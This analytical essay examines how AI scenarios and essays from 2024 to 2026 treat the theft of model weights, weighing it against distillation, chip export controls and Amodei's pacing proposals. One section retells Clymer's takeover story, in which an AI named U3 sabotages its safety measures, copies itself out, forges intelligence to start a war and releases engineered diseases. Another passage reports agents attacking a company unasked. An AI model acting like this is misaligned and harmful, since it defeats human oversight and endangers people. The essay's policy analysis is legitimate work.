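In *AI 2027*, a theft helps China stay in the race, and in one of the two endings the race kills almost everyone. Other scenarios and essays from 2025 reach equally grim endings, or fairly hopeful ones, without a state stealing a model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes humanity gradually losing control of its own institutions and never mentions theft. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention stolen or leaked weights twice, both times as a shock that society should be able to absorb. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI called U3 reaches rival nations by spreading itself.

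An author may leave out theft because it is off the subject, or because they think it is unlikely, unimportant or already prevented. These texts contain some evidence of which reason applies.

### Nobody has to steal what everyone already uses

Kulveit and colleagues start from why institutions treat people fairly well. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish government has to keep much of its population fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. They compare this with states that get their income from oil, whose governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every government would be in that position.

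This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer steer the economy or the state. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues leave out theft even though they take the dangers of AI seriously and think this process could plausibly end in human extinction.

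The paper also describes competition between states. A country that relies on people for its defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI, so each government has a reason to hand over more. This competition is over how much of the country each government lets AI run, which a spy can't steal, rather than over who has the better model, as in *AI 2027*.

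If one government stole a rival's best model, it could automate its offices and army somewhat sooner, and others would hurry to keep up. The outcome would be the same but might come earlier. Perfect security wouldn't prevent that outcome, because a government whose model is a few months out of date is under the same pressure to use it. Leaving out theft therefore fits the view that it is possible but unimportant. Kulveit and colleagues define their scenario as one in which AI "advances and proliferates" without necessarily making sudden jumps, and they conclude that people could lose control through "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Theft is also somewhat outside their subject, since they mention cyberattacks in the introduction as a kind of misuse that other researchers already study.

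Theft might still matter to Kulveit and colleagues' argument in a way they don't consider. A government feels pressure from abroad only if a foreign rival is close behind. With a secure lead of several years, it could keep people in important posts and tax AI heavily, two of the remedies they suggest, without being overtaken. They warn that such restraint works much less well unless most countries join in, because otherwise the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. A rival that stole the leader's model would bring that problem back.

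But a secure lead would relieve only the foreign pressure, because companies at home would still compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments could be tempted to replace human administrators with AI even without a rival, since AI may cost less in the long run and doesn't challenge authority out of conviction.

Theft could also decide one country's future even if it changed little for the world. Dictators depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over much of that work and detect unrest before it becomes dangerous. A regime that couldn't build such a system might be able to steal one. If it had the chips to run it, its citizens would lose their last means of resistance sooner than they otherwise would.

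*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Stealing a model doesn't itself interrupt progress, but the victim's response might. In *AI 2027*, the United States answers China's theft with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. A war there could cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips, which might stop the slow handover to AI for years. Scenarios that leave out theft therefore omit one way gradual change could become a sudden crisis.

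Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to this. They claim that people could lose control even if nothing dramatic happens, and they don't have to predict that nothing dramatic will happen to make that claim. They are right to set aside theft, war and treacherous AI for this purpose, because a reader persuaded only by a theft would have missed the argument. But their scenario is a weak guide to how likely a smooth transition is.

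A gradual scenario can also include attackers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes damage from AI that builds up slowly until some event triggers a collapse, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that her account relies largely on people such as cyberattackers. In her scenario, a stolen model could add to the damage or trigger the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues leave attackers out mainly because they locate the cause in ordinary incentives, not because their scenario is slow.

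### The thief gets a model, but still has to put it to use

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in the same month as *AI 2027* and disagree with its main premises. They think AI will change a great deal, but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They distinguish developing a new method, such as a better language model, from building products with it and from the slow process of getting organisations to use those products.

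Their main historical example is the electric motor. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That survey is now two years old, and it counts hours of use rather than what people achieved.

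A country that steals a model gets the method but has to do everything else itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an advance in AI eventually raises a country's output by 15 per cent, spread evenly over 30 years of adoption. A rival that starts a year early by stealing the model would have output half a per cent higher than otherwise, which is barely noticeable. In *AI 2027*, a year's head start would be decisive, because at the end of 2027 OpenBrain makes more than 80 years of ordinary progress in training methods in a single month.

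Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think AI's benefits and dangers both come mainly from its use. They therefore don't need to refute the intelligence explosion. A thief who started one would keep improving their methods, but would still face regulators, untrained staff and factories built for other purposes.

This is persuasive for hospitals and factories, but much less so for the organisations most likely to steal a model or receive a stolen one. An intelligence service has few regulators to satisfy and could use a model for hacking almost at once. An AI company could use it for research within days. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. That is reasonable for an essay about society and the economy, but it means the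 essay doesn't address Aschenbrenner's main reason for fearing theft, which was that he expected superintelligence to decide wars.

Narayanan and Kapoor do have a partial answer on hacking. AI also helps defenders, who can find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. They mention that Google already uses language models this way, and they think such tools often favour the defence. But defenders need access to a model at least as good as the attacker's, and early enough to act on what it finds. If a state stole an unreleased model, the attackers would have it first and most defenders wouldn't know it existed. Giving the makers of important software early access would reduce this problem, and would fit their wish to see AI widely available for defence.

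In its chapters on policy, the essay includes "theft of the weights of a proprietary model" in a list of shocks, next to the release of an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to withstand such shocks without much harm, through early warning systems, stronger defences and more technical expertise in government. A few pages later, they also cite leaked weights in arguing against nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint".

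A simple calculation supports them. If five companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 72 per cent. A government that had prepared only for the case in which nobody loses a model would then have no defence left. Aschenbrenner might reply that a government project could get the yearly risk far below 5 per cent, but the total risk would still grow with every company and every year.

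That is a strong reason to have other defences, but it does little to justify neglecting the weights. If better security delays a theft by two years, software companies have two more years to repair flaws, and health authorities have the same time to tighten their checks on who can order dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor object to making secrecy the main defence, but they don't recommend lax security. They approve of the ordinary principle that people should have only the computer access their work requires.

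Narayanan and Kapoor list theft next to open release, which shows how little importance they attach to it. They think governments should cautiously encourage open models, so a theft accidentally does something close to what they favour. But defenders can study a published model the same day, whereas a secret theft gives the model to an attacker without alerting them. *Superintelligence Strategy* ranked publication as the greater danger because terrorists could download the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy relies on prepared defenders, which gives them some reason to fear secret theft more, but they don't compare the two.

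Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training a leading model costs too little to deter a state, and that the knowledge needed is already widespread. If so, a large state can build such a model without stealing one. The claim about cost is hard to dispute for China, but China's main difficulty has always been that it has fewer of the best chips. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that this shortage won't keep it well behind.

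### A model that copies itself out needs no thief

In Clymer's story, U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its creators' computers. It sabotages its safety measures, then spreads to rival nations and to its own independent networks around the world. It forges intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases, some built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in normal living things. With human collaborators and secretly prepared factories, it outpaces the remaining governments. The few survivors live in places that U3 manages.

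A human thief has to break into the company, find the weights, take a very large file out unnoticed and then find chips to run it on. An AI that the company uses is already inside and doesn't have to recruit anyone. The company may have given it access to internal systems so that it can write software or watch for intruders. By the time U3 spreads, it already controls the computers that would have to stop it, so defences designed to keep foreign hackers out would do little against it.

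The copies also do much of what a theft does in other scenarios, since they put U3 in rival nations without those nations taking any risk. But the nations gain much less than China does from the model it steals in *AI 2027*, because the copies work for U3 from the start instead of for the country that has them. That country becomes a base for an enemy it may not know about.

A theft would therefore probably not change the ending. If a foreign government stole U3 at its most capable, it would get an AI with the same hidden aims. There is a small chance that the theft would help, because U3 sabotages safety work at the company that built it, and researchers elsewhere might notice what its creators had missed if they examined a stolen copy with their own tools. They would need to be patient and suspicious, and the thieves in these scenarios usually are not.

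An earlier theft of a weaker model that shared none of U3's aims might matter more. It could give the thief an independent AI to check the claims of others, or just add another rushed AI project. The theft might also make the war easier to start, because forged intelligence works best on governments that already suspect each other, and a real theft would give them good reason to.

Theft therefore matters little in Clymer's story, because the copy escapes whether or not anyone tries to steal it. David Sacks gave a different reason for thinking theft matters little when he suggested that Chinese models were already as good as those on sale in America. Clymer also does not assume that anyone has made the weights safe from spies. A company could in principle keep foreign intelligence services out and still lose control of a model it trusts, but Thiergart's standard would count that as a security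 failure, because it treats the developer's own models as possible insider threats.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself. They classify this as misalignment, which they call by far the most speculative of the catastrophic risks they discuss. Their remedy is much the same as for criminals and terrorists: protect power grids, computer networks and the supply of dangerous materials, whoever the attacker is. This would be hard to apply to Clymer's U3, which has its own factories and can avoid suppliers who would screen its orders. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that no company or government would give an AI that much power before it had proved itself in less important work, and that people would notice a faulty one early and shut it down. The disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI could behave well for long enough to earn that trust. If it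 could, protecting weights from human thieves would address only part of the problem.

An AI agent can also attack computers outside its test environment, such as another company's, by sending commands while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A break-in by an agent therefore doesn't show that a model can copy its own weights.

### When the danger is a small group that already has the weights

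Clymer's story would become a story about a coup if the superhuman AI obeyed its owners, a small group of company leaders or officials, and they used it to seize power over their own country. No one needs to steal the model in this scenario because the people who misuse it already have access. Unlike an insider who sells the weights, they don't have to copy anything without permission.

A theft could change this ending. If a foreign government stole the model, the group would no longer be the only one with superhuman advice and hacking, and it might face resistance from abroad. But the group could also use the foreign threat to justify emergency powers. Which effect is stronger would depend on how quickly the public learned of the coup and the theft.

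Measures against theft sometimes conflict with measures against coups. Aschenbrenner's plan and OpenBrain's measures in *AI 2027* both cut the number of people who know a company's main secrets. This leaves fewer possible spies, but also fewer people who could refuse to take part in a coup or warn others about it. Secret government data centres with constant monitoring of staff raise the same problem. Someone who mainly fears a coup may therefore have reason to say little about theft, or to worry about how others propose to stop it.

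Some measures avoid this conflict. Aschenbrenner also wants several people to approve any code before it runs, which would hinder a spy, a conspirator and a misaligned AI alike. Outside inspectors could check on a project's leaders without being able to copy the model. A government that wanted protection from both dangers would prioritize such measures over simply reducing the number of people who know.

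### Lost jobs and gentle progress

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about an economic collapse, which it calls "a scenario, not a prediction". The story is written as a memo to investors from June 2028. Very capable AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, and their lost wages have wiped out consumer spending, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Bloomberg thought that week's fall in share prices might be the first caused partly by a "self-published work of fiction".

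Such a collapse is conceivable because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour makes up around 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending around 70 per cent. If wages fall and nothing replaces them, households buy less, and companies lose customers even as their costs go down. Askwho Casts AI, which recorded the essay, lists sections on an "Intelligence Displacement Spiral" and on a chain of connected financial bets, which suggests that the damage spreads from jobs to the financial system.

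Stealing a model wouldn't break this spiral. If the thief sold access cheaply, employers could replace staff for less and the collapse might come sooner. The AI companies would also lose revenue, which would hurt the investors who had paid for their data centres. But the spiral begins because AI works well and companies buy it, which would happen with or without a theft. The scenario is about what abundant AI does to markets, and theft is mostly outside its scope, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about whether China will steal a model.

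Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, is a harder case because he is the chief executive of OpenAI. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought superintelligence was close, and he wrote that the takeoff had started, but he expected it to feel gradual. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that "we'll all get better stuff". He describes humanity as close to building superintelligence, where Aschenbrenner would have written about America and China.

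If progress is smooth and nearly everyone shares in it, the owner of a stolen model mainly loses some customers. An author who draws this conclusion must also assume that rival governments will see progress the same way. A government that thought a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide a war would try to steal the model however gentle the economic effects were, and it might use the model as a weapon.

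As the head of a company, Altman also had little reason to tell customers and investors how easily a foreign state might steal its main product, whatever his security staff told him. His optimism is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's security, though it is better evidence of the future he wanted people to expect.

### Scenario sets that contain more than one future

RAND published eight scenarios about AGI in 2025, and Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

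"The New '90s" can last only if rivals don't get the leader's models, or can't make much use of them. In 2024 RAND doubted that the most capable attackers could be stopped, but America could still stay ahead if security improved greatly, if China had too few chips to exploit a theft, or if China didn't make the theft a priority. In "Cold War 2", a stolen model would do little for a rival that was already level with America, but theft could be one of the ways the world got there from "The New '90s".

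Theft would still matter during a halt. After the malfunction in "The Corked Bottle", companies could stop training new models and still have the old weights in storage. A state that had copied those weights earlier could keep running them, which would be harder for inspectors to detect than training a successor because it would take far fewer chips. The countries taking part in the halt would have to guard or destroy the weights they held and find out who else had them.

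The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, built them by consulting experts and combining different values of a few important variables. According to Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, the two main variables are the pace of progress and whether a few actors or many control development. The table's entries about theft are inferences from these variables, not summaries of the five stories.

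| | A few actors control development | Many actors control development |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances rapidly towards autonomous, general systems | A theft can end a monopoly if the thief has enough chips | A theft strengthens one competitor among several |
| AI levels off at narrower uses | A theft costs the owner sales and gives the thief a product | A theft saves the thief some development costs |

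Only the top left entry describes the kind of theft Aschenbrenner feared. Someone who expects either a plateau or many equal competitors can accept everything he says about poor security and still consider theft a minor matter. An author may therefore leave theft out either because he thinks AI will disappoint or because he thinks everyone will have it.

Scenario sets have a weakness in dealing with theft, because each scenario normally fixes at the start whether few or many actors control AI, and a theft can change that halfway through. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends using the scenarios to test policies against a range of futures. To prepare for theft, a government would also need to test whether a policy still works when one of those futures turns into another. For example, a government might closely supervise three companies because only those three could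 build dangerous models. If somebody copied one of the models, the supervision would still work at all three companies, but the government would have no control over the copy.

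## 2026: distillation, chips and pacing in Amodei's and Anthropic's essays

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose models are among those a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks the country with the best AI could gain a lasting military advantage. But when he explains how China might catch up, he concentrates on chips, and since 2026 he and Anthropic have also pointed to distillation. He wants companies to guard their weights, but he discusses this mainly as a matter of public safety.

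### Chips come first

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes the good that AI could do. Its companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the dangers. It repeats the earlier essay's definition of "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. The chips that trained the model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this definition, a state needs chips both to train the model and to run enough copies of it. In the 2026 essay, Amodei also calls for strict export controls on critical hardware.

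Amodei had made the case for chip export controls a year earlier in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a week after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get them, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He thought smugglers could supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because a hundred billion dollars of trade is much harder to hide than a billion.

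Amodei doesn't mention stolen weights or stolen methods in that essay. In a footnote, he says he takes no position on distillation and will believe DeepSeek's own account of how it trained its models.

Amodei's forecast of a world in which only America and its allies have powerful AI assumes that nobody steals it. Training such a model may take millions of chips, but a thief could run fewer copies of it on far fewer chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips at the time. If a million chips can run a million copies, DeepSeek's could run 50,000. America would have far more, but 50,000 copies would still be worrying if each were a better researcher than a Nobel Prize winner. Export controls would limit how much China could do with a stolen model, but America and its allies would no longer be the only ones to have it.

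The essay also contains figures for what a stolen method might be worth. Amodei writes that AI companies regularly discover improvements that make training cheaper, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. He guesses that together they cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold improvement equals six months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold one equals about 20 months. Stealing one of the rare large improvements would help China more than smuggling in a good many chips, unless Chinese researchers were about to find it themselves.

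Amodei thinks that companies often rediscover each other's methods independently, and he explains DeepSeek's R1 without assuming a leak from OpenAI. Companies had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million already brought large gains, and anyone with a strong base model could get them. He expected such easy gains to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. If he was right, OpenAI's secret was worth little in late 2024 because the first steps were cheap to repeat. Methods that took far more expensive experiments to discover would be harder to rediscover and more worth stealing.

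### From a footnote to "industrial espionage"

Sixteen months later his company had taken a position on distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, sets out two scenarios for the competition between America and China. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have good researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy but far too few chips, and that they stay close to American companies by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by getting access to American models that they aren't supposed to use.

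Anthropic says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts and collect a model's answers to train their own models, which it calls "systematic industrial espionage". It says they also use American models as tools in their own AI research. This second use involves no copying. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 largely to get an automated research assistant, but a Chinese laboratory has less need to steal one if it can rent a slightly weaker assistant under a false name.

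In Anthropic's good scenario, the US government enforces its chip controls strictly and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the bad scenario, the government leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

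Neither scenario includes a theft of weights, though Anthropic's premises suggest that one would be very damaging. Anthropic says that a government could start using a new military capability within weeks. It also imagines that a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, before an American one did, which would have given the CCP the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. A spy who copied Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave it to its partners in April would have given the CCP much the same chance.

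Anthropic doesn't seem to consider weight theft unlikely, since its own safety roadmap puts security first among the things it has to improve. A better explanation is the paper's purpose, which is to ask the government for things only a government can provide, such as money for enforcing export controls and a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal. A company can do much of the work of guarding its weights itself, and it has no commercial reason to tell Congress and its customers how well it guards them. Anthropic also sees distillation happen on its own servers, whereas it might never learn of a successful theft.

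*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published a month later, does address stolen weights. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass an inspector's tests before anyone may sell them. His proposed rules would require developers to protect their weights to a strong standard, test their own defences regularly and work with the government against "major threat actors". He lists these duties in the section on public safety, alongside mandatory tests of whether models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The section on geopolitics, where he wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries, doesn't mention weights.

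That division is hard to justify given how much he thinks a lead is worth. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. By that comparison, a theft that erased a three-year lead would be among the biggest geopolitical events of the century. He also proposes much less than Aschenbrenner does. An aviation-style regulator can require background checks and locked doors, but it can do little against a top-priority operation by Chinese intelligence. Only the clause about working with the government is relevant to that threat, and Amodei doesn't say what the government should contribute.

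In July, several large companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Amodei wrote his own letter explaining why Anthropic had not signed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his ranking of the ways China could catch up. He calls denying China chips the "most efficient and direct way" to stop it building the most powerful models. He says distillation matters because it lets China partly evade the chip controls. In his view, it can't make Chinese models equal to American ones, but it can bring them within a few months of them.

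According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same letter, Amodei also spoke of authoritarian regimes stealing AI for their armies and intelligence services, and offered the chip ban as the remedy. On that reading, the ban is a backup in case security fails, which is reasonable as long as the ban holds.

American export controls on chips are under some strain. The government allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 per cent surcharge, and some shipments left in July 2026. An official told Congress that the quantity was trivial.

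### What the accusations rest on

Guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation, because a distiller needs only the answers that any customer gets. To stop it, the developer has to recognise suspicious accounts among millions of honest ones, which takes different staff and tools. The distiller gets only part of the model's ability, and gets it late.

The public dispute is partly about words. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The government calls the same technique "theft" when a company uses it on somebody else's model without permission. Anthropic wants a law that says so, which suggests that the present law is unclear. By September 2026 the Trump administration had not put sanctions on any of the Chinese companies it accused of distillation. China could respond to sanctions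 by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

An American developer can show that certain accounts asked unusually many questions of an unusual kind, but it can't see what the people behind them did with the answers. Anthropic tries to fill this gap with Chinese testimony. It cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese companies depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from producing their own training data. These statements are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own word, even though Anthropic selected them. They make it likely that distillation is common, but they are much weaker evidence of how far along China would be without it.

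ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference of about seven months. The author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader saves energy by staying out of the wind. Chinese companies also copy efficiency gains that Americans have already proved, buy similar training material for less and read American researchers' posts. The author also lists gossip at San Francisco parties and spies who steal secrets or weights.

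Another comparison suggests that chips alone can't explain the size of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind and says that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guesses, a company with a sixteenth of the chips would need two years to match an American model, because it would have to wait for methods to improve sixteenfold. Chinese companies take about a quarter of that time.

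Some of the difference has innocent causes. Several American companies share the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers, so no single model gets close to all of them. Chinese companies have also made real improvements of their own, as Amodei said of DeepSeek in 2025, and the count may omit chips rented abroad. Distillation probably explains part of the rest, and stolen secrets could explain another part, but nobody can separate the two from outside. Someone who believes Coxon's claim that Chinese spies are inside the American companies can attribute the whole gap of six and a half months to theft, while Anthropic attributes it to distillation and evaded export controls.

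### A short gap protects released models better than unreleased ones

If Chinese companies can match an American model within about six months, stealing one that is already on sale gains little. A thief who needs two months to take the weights and set them up has an advantage for perhaps four more months. After that, a Chinese model of similar quality is available, quite possibly for free, since 80,000 Hours says most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Anthropic sees them moving away from this practice. If they do, other countries and criminal groups will wait longer than China for a comparable model, and a stolen American one will be worth more to them.

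Sacks had a short gap in mind when he suggested that America's models weren't far enough ahead to be worth much worry. A short gap also strengthens Zuckerberg's argument for publishing weights. But four months could still matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, and hackers need only a few weeks with a better model to break into systems whose owners haven't yet found the flaws.

Above all, estimates of the gap compare models that outsiders can test. A company may be using a better model internally, and nobody can distill a model they can't query. Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A state that had stolen the model could have looked for the same flaws without telling anyone. Distillation was hardly an alternative to theft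 at that stage, because few people outside Anthropic had access.

So distillation replaces only some thefts. It gives a rival a cheap and nearly riskless way to approximate the models American companies sell, which removes much of the reason to steal them. But a rival can't distill the models those companies keep to themselves, which are the ones Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expect China to want.

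### Slowing down raises the price of a theft

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with authoritarian governments if they will accept verification. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

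Amodei also says that the United States can keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown. According to NDTV, he wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible", and his measures include ending sales of advanced chips to China, cracking down on smuggling and acting against unauthorised distillation. They target the same two channels as Anthropic's scenarios, chips and distillation. This addresses the worry that China will use them to catch up while America waits, but a slowdown also changes the value of a stolen model.

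Suppose, for illustration, that America is 12 months ahead and that China makes a normal year's progress over the next year whatever America does. The table shows who is ahead at the end of that year.

| | No theft | China steals the best American model at the start |
|---|---|---|
| America works at full speed | America, by 12 months | Neither |
| America works at half speed | America, by 6 months | China, by 6 months |

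The theft cuts America's lead by 12 months at either speed, leaving it level with China at full speed and behind at half speed. A government that knew this would find it much harder to agree to a slowdown, or to continue one after discovering a theft.

A stolen model also stays useful for longer if its developer takes twice as long to replace it. The three-month delay that reassures the Americans in *AI 2027* would then not be enough.

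The problem is most serious for models that can do AI research on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. American companies might then own a model capable of starting an intelligence explosion but obey the law and not let it do so. A thief would not be bound by that law and, with enough chips, could use the stolen model to start one. A similar situation is central to the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, in which China gets a copy of Agent-4 shortly before Washington orders the original shut down.

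Pacing also has advantages for security. If companies used one or two extra years to improve security, that would cover 20 to 40 per cent of the time RAND thought the missing defences might take. Amodei mostly wants the time for alignment research, but companies could do both in that time. Companies in less of a hurry would also have less reason to take shortcuts that make their models easy to steal.

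The evaluators he proposes could themselves be a security risk, though. He wants them to have access like an employee's and to examine training processes as well as finished models, so they would learn some of the secrets that a foreign intelligence service would most like to know. Dean counted about a thousand employees with such knowledge at a company, and a few evaluators would add little to that number. But a team that worked at several companies would know the methods of all of them, which would make its members more attractive targets for a spy than almost any single employee.

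ChinaTalk disputes the table's assumption that China would keep its normal pace. It argues that if Chinese companies depend on following American ones, they will also slow down when there is less to follow. If the government limits American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research, America would give up part of its lead but probably not all. If the companies instead keep building at full speed but hold new models back for safety tests, America might keep or even extend its lead, because a six-month delay also deprives Chinese companies of six months of new models to learn from.

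This is a good reply to people who think that any slowdown lets China take the lead, but theft weakens it. If Chinese companies stay six to seven months behind the released models, and American companies hold back their best models for another six months, the Chinese companies will be 12 to 13 months behind the best unreleased model. The delay would make distillation less useful, but it would also add six months to the lead a thief could erase by stealing that model. A country that had been content to follow the leader would have a new reason to send spies. It could also keep learning from the stolen model while everyone else waited for the release.

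A held-back model is easier to guard in one respect, because its owner can keep it in a few well-protected places, whereas a released model has to run wherever the customers are. Delaying release therefore makes the model harder to steal if the company is careful, but it also makes the model more worth stealing. Which effect is larger depends on how the company uses the model in the meantime. If thousands of copies are doing research in every data centre the company has, most of that protection is lost.

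### The critics ask mainly about the race

Amodei's plan has drawn opposite criticisms. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the familiar complaint that America would be holding itself back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't think the companies should police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Neither complaint is directly about theft, but a theft would strengthen Leavy's, for the reason shown in the table.

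Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one kind of model becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter as well. If these matter as much as he thinks, someone who steals a model also gains little more than a useful product, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

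ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacks the May scenarios for assuming that the next two years will decide everything. It notes that Amodei named 2026 or 2027 in his DeepSeek essay and that Anthropic now writes about 2028. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic says only that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. But the date matters for theft, as it did in Kannegieter's dispute with Aschenbrenner, because if the decisive period is short, one well-timed theft could ruin the plan and leave no time to recover.

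Bauschard also asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The first reactions to the pacing essay were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

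A Chinese leader who takes Amodei at his word would see a plan to deny China chips, cut off its access to American models and keep it as far behind as possible during the technology's most important years. If the plan worked, stealing weights or secrets would be one of the few fast ways left to catch up. Amodei's chip controls and the state-proof security that Aschenbrenner wanted therefore depend on each other. The controls give China more reason to steal the weights, but they also keep a successful theft from making the two countries equal.

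## What each treatment of theft shows about its authors' assumptions

Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear much the same Chinese advance, but Amodei relies mainly on chip controls to keep America ahead, while Aschenbrenner relies mainly on guarded data centres. The table compares the main texts on six questions. It omits *Gradual Disempowerment* and Clymer's takeover story because neither has a thief.

| Text | Who takes what? | How likely is it? | When? | What can the thief do? | How does the victim respond? | What do the authors recommend? |
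|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | China takes secrets, then weights | Secrets: expected. Weights: likely if China makes them its top priority, under 10% with a government project | Secrets by mid-2026, weights around the arrival of AGI | Start its own intelligence explosion | Races, with little time for safety | The government takes charge of security |
| Zuckerberg's open-source essay (2024) | China takes weights | Likely, no figure | Undated | Use models that start-ups and universities lack | Not covered | Publish the weights and work with allied governments |
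| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Rival powers or terrorists take weights | Hard to prevent if a superpower tries, no figure | When a rival's project looks threatening | Terrorists could make weapons; a rival power gains a capable AI | Not covered | Deterrence between powers, security against terrorists and insiders |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) | China takes weights and research | Companies "almost certainly" penetrated | Already, and again near superintelligence | Finish the work while sabotaging the American project | May not notice for months | A secure national project that also disrupts rivals |
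| *AI 2027* (2025) | China takes weights and secrets | No odds for the event in the plot | February 2027 | Do research at half the leader's pace by August | Tightens security; its cyberattacks fail | Nothing, as it is a forecast |
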